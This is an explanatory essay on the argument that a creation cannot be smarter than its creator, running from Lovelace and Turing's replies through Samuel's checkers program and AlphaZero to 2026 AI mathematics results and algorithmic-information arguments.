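# The intuition that a creation can never be smarter than its creator

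## What does the idea claim, and how did Turing answer it?

The belief that a creation can never be smarter than its creator is an informal argument against the possibility of superhuman machines. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human at a stated task, not necessarily at everything. Proponents reason that a computer contains only what its programmers put into it, so it cannot know or do more than they can. Some conclude that fears about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) are groundless. The argument is older than the electronic computer. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote its most quoted statement in 1843, about a mechanical computer that existed only as a design. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, published the most quoted reply in 1950.

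The technology writer Kevin Kelly states the intuition sympathetically in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on the website The Technium. Puppets do not breathe, statues do not reproduce and paintings do not grow. Something seems to be lost in the making, and after a lifetime of such cases people expect a copy to fall short of the original. For minds, this raises the question of where the extra intelligence would come from if people built something smarter than themselves. Kelly asks, "Surely their smartness can't come from our relative dumbness, right?"

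Kelly does not accept this as a general law. He thinks makers do produce things greater than themselves, which he calls "up-creation". Schoolchildren carry calculators that are far better than they are at arithmetic, and evolution produced human minds with little or no intelligence of its own. Kelly's own doubt is about whether humans are intelligent enough to design a better mind. A frog's mind could not do it and a chimpanzee's probably could not, so perhaps the human mind also falls below the necessary threshold. This is a conjecture about human intelligence that evidence could settle, rather than a principle about all creators. Kelly had little evidence, and the only promising example was the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, which he discounted because Kasparov had been rattled. Machines have since achieved far more.

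### Three claims

The intuition runs together three claims:

- The origination claim: nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in.
- The ceiling claim: a made thing cannot be more capable than its maker.
- The control claim: what people make stays under their control.

Any one of these three claims can be false while the other two are true. The engineers who designed a pocket calculator supplied every procedure in it, and its owner can switch it off at will, yet it multiplies faster and more accurately than any of them. The origination and control claims hold here, but the ceiling claim fails. The computer worm that the student Robert Morris released in 1988 contained only his instructions and was in no sense cleverer than he was, but it spread through thousands of machines before anyone could stop it, so only the control claim fails. Only the origination claim would fail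 for a program that picked musical notes according to the decay of a lump of radium, produced only tunes worse than its author's, and stopped when she unplugged it. Neither she nor anyone else would have put those tunes in.

The origination claim and the ceiling claim seem to support each other because both mistakenly treat ability as a substance that passes from maker to machine. If it were, a machine could have no more ability than its maker put in, and the ceiling claim would follow from the origination claim. But a programmer who writes down the rule for long multiplication gives the machine a procedure rather than some of her own skill, and how well the procedure performs depends on what carries it out.

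### Descartes's principle

René Descartes held an earlier version of this idea. In *Meditations III-IV* (1641), he took it as evident that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He held that a stone can begin to exist only if whatever produces it contains everything in the stone, and that only something at least as perfect as heat can warm a cold object. The cause may contain these things "formally", just as they are in the effect, or "eminently", in some higher form. Descartes used the principle to try to prove that God exists, arguing that his idea of an infinite being could not have come from a finite mind.

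Descartes ranks "reality" by kind of thing, not by ability, so his principle differs from the ceiling claim it resembles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Theory of Ideas*, his scale has three levels. Infinite substance is at the top, followed by finite substances, such as a mind or a body, and then modes, which are ways for a substance to be, as a shape is a way for a body to be. Each level depends for its existence on the one above. A programmer and a computer would both be on the middle level. Skill at chess would presumably be a mode, and a strong player's skill is no more real than a weak player's, so no chess result could violate the principle.

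The causal principle implies that a creation can't be smarter than its creator only if we add that greater skill is greater reality. The Jesuit writer Coppens adds a similar premise in an argument about life in *Logic and Mental Philosophy*. He argues that an effect cannot be superior to its cause, that living bodies have essences superior to those of non-living ones, and that life therefore cannot come from non-living matter. His conclusion depends on the ranking of essences, which the causal principle does not support.

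In *From Objection I (Caterus)*, the theologian Caterus objects that an idea needs no cause. Descartes replies that if someone has in mind the idea of a very intricate machine, the intricacy must come from a real machine the person once saw, a wide knowledge of mechanics, or "a very subtle intelligence" that could invent the design unaided. One can accept this, because it concerns the machine's design and not what the machine does afterwards. The inventor of a calculating machine must have the gears in mind but doesn't need to know the results it will produce. Descartes also wrote of the "total" cause, which for a modern program's ability includes the computer, the data and the work of many other people. So even if the principle did rank skills, it would not limit the program to the ability of any single maker. *Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite* (2020)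 starts from the fact that philosophers usually regard the causal premise as doubtful.

### What Lovelace wrote

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, but never completed it. It was to take its instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns in a Jacquard loom. A summary from the University of Oklahoma describes it as a programmable computer rather than just a calculator. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace added seven notes, lettered A to G, to her translation of a French article about the engine.

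Lovelace opened Note G by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers. She also warned against undervaluing the Engine after seeing through the exaggeration. In a famous passage, she then wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any mathematical truth, and that its purpose is to help people use what they already know.

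This is the origination claim, made about one machine. Lovelace did not make the ceiling claim or discuss whether a machine could surpass its maker. She plainly expected the Engine to be more accurate than people. Note F concerns results that human brains "find it difficult or impossible to work out unerringly", and her example is the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated some 295 coefficients for it. Their results differed even in sign in fourteen cases, and of the rest only 101 agreed exactly. She wrote that the Engine would entirely remove errors made in the calculation. She also noticed that one could invent an arbitrary formula, run the Engine on it, and get numbers nobody would otherwise have thought to obtain. She expected little practical use from that and called it a "philosophical amusement".

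### Turing's replies

*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces how Lovelace's words entered the modern debate through the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote to *The Times* about the new computers in 1946 and quoted her in a 1949 book. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He then addressed nine objections. The sixth, which he called Lady Lovelace's objection, was that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

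Turing began by agreeing with Hartree, who had quoted Lovelace and added that her statement did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn. It meant only that the machines built or planned in her day did not seem capable of this. On that reading, she was reporting the evidence available to her, and there is nothing to refute. This seems a fair account of Note G, given how the note begins, but it does not address the stronger objection that later readers took from her.

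He then went further than Hartree and suggested that the Analytical Engine may have been able to think for itself after all. A discrete-state machine moves by definite steps between distinct states. A universal digital computer can mimic any such machine if it has enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, and the Engine was universal in this sense. So if any discrete-state machine can think for itself, a sufficiently large and fast Analytical Engine could too. The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that such a thinking machine is possible, and Turing offered no example. It does rule out the view that Babbage's design was the wrong kind of machine while some later digital computer is the right kind, because the two differ only in size, speed and program.

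One variant of the idea says that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing answered with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun, and asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from applying well-known general principles. His answer shows that a strict enough standard of novelty would disqualify people as well as machines, but not that machines meet a looser one. Turing himself said that it parries the objection only "for a moment".

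Turing thought a better variant of Lovelace's objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he replied that machines often surprised him. He would hurriedly assume that two voltages were the same, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. Critics have found this the weakest of his replies. In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Sylvie Delacroix calls the variant a peculiar translation of what Lovelace wrote. She argues that any event we fail to foresee can surprise us in the trivial sense, and that even a rainbow can cause the deeper surprise that makes us rethink something. Mark Halpern, who defends Lovelace in The American Scholar, gives the example of a stage magician who promises to make an elephant vanish and whose audience would be even more surprised if he failed than if he succeeded.

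The critics are right that surprise is no test of originality, since a faulty thermometer could have surprised Turing just as his voltages did. But he used the reply against one formulation of the objection, and it does refute that formulation. Delacroix sets a more demanding standard for originating something and applies it to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In one game it played "move 37", whose value no expert had anticipated. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), Delacroix grants that the move forced experts to reconsider their understanding of the game. But the rules already allowed the move, and she argues that finding it took only "operational" autonomy, like that of a pupil who has mastered long division. Originating something takes "creative" autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules or conventions one has been given. This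 is a reasonable definition, but a machine could lack all originality in this sense and still play better than everyone who built it. So even if machines can't originate anything by Delacroix's definition, that doesn't support the claim that a creation can never be smarter than its creator.

### Knowing the rules and knowing what follows

Turing's best reply comes at the end of his answer to the objection. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rests on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that when a mind learns a fact, it immediately sees all the consequences of that fact. People who assume this will see no value in merely working consequences out.

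Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the point completely. A program that plays it perfectly needs little more than this:

```
value(board, player to move):
    if X has three in a row, return +1
    if O has three in a row, return -1
    if the board is full, return 0
    try each empty square and find the value of the new board
    return the highest of these if X is to move, the lowest if O is
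```

The procedure applies itself to every position that can follow from the current one, down to the finished games, and passes the results back up. At each turn the program plays the move with the best value for its own side. The first three lines are the rules for ending a game. The last two add the assumption that each player wants to win, and none of the lines contains advice about corners or centres.

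The procedure returns 0 for the empty board, which means that neither side can force a win. It finds that if X starts in a corner, O has only one safe reply, the centre, and the other seven squares all lose. For example, suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9 along the rows, and X takes 1 and O takes 2. X takes 7, threatening the left column, so O must block at 4. X then takes 5, which threatens both diagonals, at 3 and at 9, and O can block only one.

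Someone who learned the game this morning could write those lines without knowing any of this. She might be a careless player who answers corner openings with an edge square, yet her program would never lose to her. It works through the 255,168 different games that the rules permit, which she doesn't do. The program plays better than its author, though it isn't superhuman, since a patient adult can also learn never to lose. Its ability came only from her instructions and the computation needed to carry them out.

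In one sense the program's author "put in" the centre reply, since it follows from what she wrote, as a theorem follows from axioms. If the origination claim means only this, it is true of every program that runs without outside input, and it doesn't limit how good the program can be. If the claim means that the author must have known the move or been able to find it herself, the example refutes it.

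### The pile and the child

Turing returned to Lovelace in the last section of his paper. An idea put into a machine, he wrote, might produce a response and then die away, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. If the pile is below the critical size, the disturbance fades, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical and give back on average less than one idea for each they receive, while a few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical. The comparison describes what origination might look like but gives no reason to expect it. Turing admitted this, calling this passage and the one after it "recitations tending to produce belief". Gonçalves reads that phrase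 as a sign that Turing knew he was writing propaganda.

Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and teaching it, which he thought would be quicker than writing an adult mind directly. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that writing an adult mind would take sixty people fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better one. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to the hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it. The teaching would work partly by rewarding behaviour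 to make it more likely and punishing behaviour to make it less likely.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict what it will do. Given that ignorance, he thought the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange". A critic could reply that the teacher might put the answers in during the lessons. In a lecture from about 1951 that Gonçalves quotes, Turing said that one could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its teacher had already planned, and called this "a gross form of cheating". Whether a machine taught without such cheating could surpass its teacher still had to be tested by experiment.

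### "Only"

Lovelace wrote that the Engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She did not write "only", but people who make the origination claim today tend to add the word. In an extract published by Mind Matters (2022), the engineer Robert Marks quotes her sentence with "[only]" inserted and goes on to conclude that AI is no more creative than a pencil.

Halpern argues that Lovelace meant both "only" and "all": the computer can do everything we know how to instruct it to do, and nothing else. He accuses Turing of a shabby trick in the 1950 paper, claiming he suggested that the absence of "only" left room for machine originality. The paper contains no such suggestion. Turing did discuss the word openly in a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he granted that the rest of her passage tempts readers to supply it. He agreed that a machine can do only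 what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he said it does not follow that we know what we are ordering. A gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

Halpern would reject that last step, and his argument does not depend on the word. He argues that what looks like thinking in a computer is human thought that programmers have "canned" in algorithms, and that the computer is only the first device to make running long algorithms practical. Crediting the computer with the result is like supposing that there is an orchestra inside a CD player. He applies the same argument to programs that learn. Nobody may yet know which feature such a program uses to recognise a cat, but he argues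 that once investigators find out, people will see the program as just more software.

This view is coherent as an account of who deserves the credit, and nothing in Turing's paper rules it out. It works less well as a defence of the origination claim. A recording reproduces a performance that musicians once gave, but nobody had used the cat-recogniser's method before the program arrived at it, and explaining the method afterwards does not make the programmer its source. Halpern also concedes the point that matters for the ceiling claim, which is that many valuable algorithms take millions or billions of steps, too many for people to carry out unaided. A program that runs such an algorithm can therefore outperform the person who wrote it.

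The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord has tried to give Lovelace's idea a stricter form. His Lovelace Test, which Mind Matters' *Lovelace* (2020) presents as a rival to Turing's, is one a program can pass only if its designers cannot explain how it produced its output. The surprises Turing got from misjudging voltages would fall far short of this, but his child machine might pass, because its teacher does not know what is happening inside it.

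### How far the replies reach

Nearly all of Turing's argument addresses the origination claim. He accepted one reading of it, that a working machine does what its program and inputs determine, but refuted another, that its makers must foresee or understand its output.

Turing had less to offer against the claim that a machine can never be smarter than its maker. In discussing another of the nine objections, "heads in the sand", he observed that people like to believe that Man is necessarily superior to the rest of creation, because then there is no danger of him "losing his commanding position". He thought this called for consolation, not refutation. Replying to an argument from mathematical logic, he remarked that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer again. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely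 intellectual fields", but these are statements of expectation. His replies remove one reason for believing the claim, that a maker must already possess whatever the machine produces, but they do not establish that a machine can surpass its maker in anything as broad as intelligence.

Turing said little about the control claim in his 1950 paper, although he wrote that a teacher can predict a pupil only "to some extent", which would already make the pupil harder to control. He addressed the claim in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, and asked where that would leave us. He expected people to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed control at length in 1960.

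Turing lacked a working example. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers better than Samuel himself.

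## How can a program become better than its programmer?

Two years after Turing's paper, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published an article called "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" He thought it could, by a method that requires no chess skill from the designer. The machine varies its rules of play at random, tries each variation in games, and keeps the rules that win. Turing had relied on an experimenter's judgment to choose between child machines, but Ashby used the results of the games. Generating many candidates and keeping those that pass a test is called selection.

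Suppose that one in 100 random sets of rules plays better than the designer. A single random set probably won't. But among 1,000 sets chosen independently, the chance that at least one plays better than the designer is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or about 99.996%. Even 459 sets give a 99% chance.

The gain depends on a test that recognises good candidates. If 10 of 1,000 candidate sets of rules are good, someone who picks one at random has a 1% chance of getting a good one. Even an imperfect test improves those odds. If it passes every good candidate and 5% of the bad ones, 10 good and about 50 bad candidates will survive, so a survivor has about a 17% chance of being good. A second test with the same error rate raises that to about 80%, if its errors are independent of the first test's.

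Chess is a good test because anyone who knows how to play can recognise checkmate, but one game is weak evidence. If a program's new rules win 55% of decisive games against the old ones, it takes about 400 such games before that lead is twice the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone moves such a result. Selecting better rules therefore takes a great many games, which a machine can play.

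Selection works far better when improvements can build on one another. If strong play depends on 20 yes-or-no choices, only one of about a million ($2^{20}$) possible combinations gets them all right. When each correct choice makes the player measurably stronger by itself, the machine can change one choice at a time, keep whatever helps, and finish after 20 comparisons. When nothing improves until all 20 are right, the machine may have to try all million combinations.

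### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel built a machine of roughly this kind in his spare time and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He chose checkers over chess because its rules are simpler.

The program first looks ahead, working out its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. The noughts-and-crosses procedure could continue to the end of every game, but Samuel estimated that doing this for checkers would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves and take $10^{21}$ centuries at three billion choices a second. His program normally looked three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and looked further, up to 20 moves, only when captures were pending.

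It then has to estimate how good each unfinished position is. Samuel used a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + \dots$$

Each $f$ is a feature of the board, such as the difference between the two sides in pieces or available moves, and each $w$ is the weight given to that feature. If pieces had a weight of 8 and available moves a weight of 1, a position with one extra piece and three fewer moves would score 8 − 3 = 5. The program passes these scores back through the tree as in noughts and crosses.

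Samuel tried two ways of learning. In the first, the program stored positions from its games with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If a stored position later turned up at the end of a three-move search, its score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Storing that result could extend the next search to nine. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played a very good opening but a poor middle game, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

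The second method changed the weights. Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move. Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking a few moves ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. It gave them less weight if the later score was lower.

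If Alpha won a game, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a poor set of weights. Alpha also used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved uninformative. This method of training a program on games against copies or earlier versions of itself is called self-play.

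Samuel noticed that if the program used its own scores to correct its scores, it could make them agree perfectly by relying on something irrelevant that never changed, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing the weight for piece advantage himself. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to lose its pieces as skilfully as possible.

In the first seven games of the first test series, the program played extremely poorly. Some fairly good amateurs who tried it between games 15 and 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching better-than-average play, but it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel then made several changes, including having Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games, because a single win might be luck.

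Samuel claimed that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The paper supports this with self-play results, sample games and opponents' opinions, but gives no score for a match against Samuel himself. The claim is still easy to believe, because a better-than-average program is already better than a programmer who plays at an average level.

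Samuel supplied the rules, the goal, the list of features and the procedure for learning. He did not supply the weights for most of the features, or say whether each of those should count for or against a player. He also resisted giving the program standard openings. Checkers experts made a small contribution, since some of the features were loosely based on ones they use. If the creator is the programmer, the claim that a creation can never be smarter than its creator failed in the 1950s. But Samuel's program came nowhere near the best human player, although for years many people believed otherwise.

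### The game against Nealey

In 1962 Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called him a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook, investigated the game for a 1997 book, which the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes. He found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had never played in the premier events. Chinook's analysis showed that the game was a draw until Nealey gave away a king on move 16. Samuel's program later made a blunder that gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it.

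Nealey said that no human had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954. Schaeffer disagreed with most of Nealey's account. In a rematch of six games by post, Nealey won one and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that the improved program still could not outplay masters.

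The 1962 win showed that the program could beat a capable player who made a serious mistake, but publicity greatly exaggerated the achievement. The exaggeration persisted for decades. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his checkers project, an official responded by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before.

### AlphaZero

Chess programs surpassed the best human players using scoring rules that programmers had based on expert knowledge and refined over decades. AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, without that knowledge or any human games. DeepMind announced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and published a fuller account in *Science* in December 2018.

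AlphaZero replaces Samuel's list of features with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable weights. The network takes a board position and estimates the result of the game. It also gives each legal move a probability, which is a guess at which moves are worth considering. The 2025 review *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* notes that earlier systems used a separate network for each output. The weights start out random, so both outputs are worthless before training.

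The program uses the network to guide a tree search. It runs hundreds of short simulations from the current position, and in each one it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the average estimated result of that move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $c$ sets how much to explore. A move that the network likes gets early attention. The second term shrinks as the search tries the move more often, so the move has to produce good results to keep that attention. AlphaZero then plays a move that the search has visited often.

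Training on self-play games moves the network's predicted results closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the share of simulations the search spent on each move. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a 10% probability, but the search finds that it works and spends 500 of 800 simulations on it. Training moves the 10% towards 62.5%. The next search starts from a better guess and can find even better moves. Samuel's Alpha had also used lookahead to correct its initial scores, but AlphaZero used it to improve the choice of moves as well as the scoring, and could learn features that nobody had listed.

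*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports, from the 2017 announcement, that DeepMind's program reached superhuman chess after about 20 million games in four hours, and that the version that beat Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, trained on about 44 million games in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to play so many games so quickly.

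In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, pointed out that both programs had a fixed minute per move, which made Stockfish's time management useless, and that Stockfish was a year-old version with far too little memory for storing positions. The 2018 paper reported a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move and a better configuration for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so no comparison could be perfectly equal, but the second match answered the main complaints.

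Stockfish's developers added their own neural network in 2020, and today's leading chess programs play far better than any human. In checkers, Schaeffer's group proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Chinook can no longer lose.

AlphaZero played chess better than the world champion and better than the DeepMind researchers who built it, one of whom, Demis Hassabis, had been a master as a boy. It learned without using human games. People still supplied the rules, the network design, the search procedure and the chips, and they decided that winning was the goal. Other researchers had invented neural networks and tree search. All of these people can be counted as creators, but their combined chess skill would not be enough to beat AlphaZero.

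### Mathematics in 2026

Systems trained on human writing are a harder case. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, including textbooks and research papers, and then reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Everyone who wrote the mathematics in its training data has some claim to be a creator. If they all count, the system has to do something the whole profession had not managed before it can be called smarter than its creators.

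Computer scientists had tried for decades to find much faster methods for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle has $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c > 0$. Researchers relied on it to show that many other problems were hard.

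Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October. $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a computer checked a formal version of the proof. An internal model at OpenAI independently found a similar result.

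The algorithm has no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The fraction multiplying $n$ falls towards zero, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant factor left out, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.16 for $2^{6000}$. By the paper's calculation, no algorithm of this type would beat the existing ones below about $2^{6000}$ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't weaken the refutation, because the hypothesis was about what happens as $n$ grows without limit.

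People had formulated the hypothesis, built the model and written the literature it drew on. The paper's 92 references include Stephen Cook's 1971 founding paper on the difficulty of such problems, and a survey of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. But nobody who wrote or read those works had found the algorithm.

The mathematician Roman Sauer described what this is like for a contributor in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The trick, and two papers that use it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered very far apart. Sauer can fairly claim some of the credit, but that is a separate question from capability, and the solutions went beyond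 anything Sauer had done with the trick.

By December there had been many successes, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, and calls the systems superhuman at finding such solutions. In the middle of 2025, the headline news had been that AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The most famous solved problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models.

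The amount of human help varied from case to case. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of its 372 results came from one AI agent given one prompt. OpenAI had chosen the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives their number as about 4,000, which means the model failed on roughly nine in ten. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. For an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic says Claude checked its own work by searching for counterexamples and downloading 54 papers to see whether the result was already known. Two staff mathematicians then examined it, and another employee helped produce the formal proof.

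AI systems, alone or with people's help, have therefore solved problems that the whole profession had failed to solve, so the ceiling claim fails even if "the creator" includes everyone whose work they learned from. The 3-SAT algorithm shows that the discovery itself doesn't always require a human partner. A defender of the claim could widen "the creator" again, to include everything that anyone could in principle work out from what humans have written. That version might be true but, as with the noughts-and-crosses program, it would not limit how good a program can be.

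### Are these only narrow skills?

A common reply is that each of these programs is good at only one thing, as a pocket calculator is, and that this has little to do with intelligence. The game programs are indeed narrow. Samuel wrote that his approach needed reprogramming for each new application. AlphaZero's learning method was general enough to use for three games, but each resulting player was still specialized. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

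Even so, surpassing the programmer at one narrow skill is enough to refute the claim as people usually state it, because the claim is supposed to follow from what making something involves. If a maker's ability limited the thing made, it would limit it at checkers too. Someone who says the limit applies only to general intelligence has to explain why it doesn't apply to the narrow skills that are part of it. They could argue that narrow skills will never combine into general intelligence, but that is a prediction about the technology rather than a principle about creators.

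The mathematical results also make "narrow" a less accurate description. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release covers most broad areas of mathematics, and that only 21% of its results are counterexamples, which a machine might be expected to find by trying many cases. The same kind of model also writes software and holds conversations. This doesn't make it better than people at everything. A mathematician who is worse than the model at proving theorems may still be better at judging which theorems are worth proving.

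The more serious limit is that Ashby's recipe needs a way to test candidates. In checkers and chess, the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics a computer can check a formal proof line by line. No test that easy and reliable exists for whether a foreign policy is wise, and nobody can play out 44 million versions of one to see which works best. In such fields people can still generate candidates and choose between them, but their choices will be only as good as their judgment.

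## Is any version of the idea true?

Julian Bigelow objected to Ashby's method of random variation and testing at a conference on cybernetics in March 1952, the same year Ashby published it. Bigelow, who had been chief engineer of John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, argued that randomness adds no information to the machine. If the designer puts in only the rules of chess and a source of noise, it is hard to see where the machine would get any knowledge of good chess.

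Bigelow was right that noise can't show a player which moves are good, since coin tosses have nothing to do with chess. But Ashby's machine uses noise only to generate candidate sets of rules. It then tests them, and the results of the tests do depend on chess. Picking one set of rules from 100 takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Clear wins and losses can supply those bits.

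A defender of Bigelow could reply that the results of a machine's games against itself follow from rules it already had, so even the games add nothing. To judge that reply, we need a way to measure how much a machine contains.

### The information argument

Mathematicians devised such a measure in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. (The computer is fixed in advance, and each program must mark its own end.) A million zeros have low complexity. So do the first million digits of pi, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will print it.

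If a program $p$ prints $x$ without taking any input, then

$$K(x) \le K(p) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of a fixed instruction to run a program and print what it prints. If the program also takes an input $y$, the limit rises to $K(p) + K(y) + c$. So there is a sense in which nothing comes out of a machine that did not go in, and in that sense the origination claim is a theorem. It is the nearest modern relative of Descartes's principle about causes and effects.

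The theorem limits the length of descriptions, not skill. The short noughts-and-crosses procedure determines the value of all 5,478 positions that can arise in the game, so a complete table of those values is hardly more complex than the procedure. With the rules of chess instead, the program would be a page or two long, and given enough time it would play perfectly. By this measure, perfect chess is probably simpler than the play of an average club member, whose habits and blunders would take much longer to describe. A tiny program that copies out a million coin tosses produces worthless output that is far more complex than the program itself.

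The perfect chess program fails in practice because it would never finish. Algorithmic complexity doesn't account for running time, so by that measure a program and everything that follows from it are equally informative. This is how AlphaZero's self-play games could add nothing to the complexity of its rules, code and random numbers, yet still provide the computation that turned them into a strong player.

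Marks's *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* overlooks that work. It compares faster computers to the bigger truck that an accountant recommends to a man who buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound and sells them at one. Marks points out that Turing's theoretical machine of the 1930s could, in principle, have done anything a modern computer does. That is true, but so could a patient clerk with a pencil, and being able to do something in principle doesn't mean a player can do it in the time allowed for a game.

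Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* presents the information argument as a parable by the engineer Eric Holloway. An inventor offers a king a machine that will produce new inventions forever. The king's adviser supposes that the shortest recipe for the machine has 100 lines. After 1,000 inventions, each with something new in it, he thinks the shortest recipe for the whole collection must have at least 1,000 lines. But 100 lines produced them all, which is a contradiction, so the machine is impossible.

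The adviser has miscounted, because a thing can differ from everything before it without needing a new line in the recipe. A five-line program, for example, can print one prime number after another and never repeat itself. The shortest recipe for the king's 1,000 inventions is no longer than the machine's 100 lines plus an instruction to stop after 1,000. This bound doesn't support Holloway's conclusions that computers "only regurgitate" and that the human mind cannot be a program.

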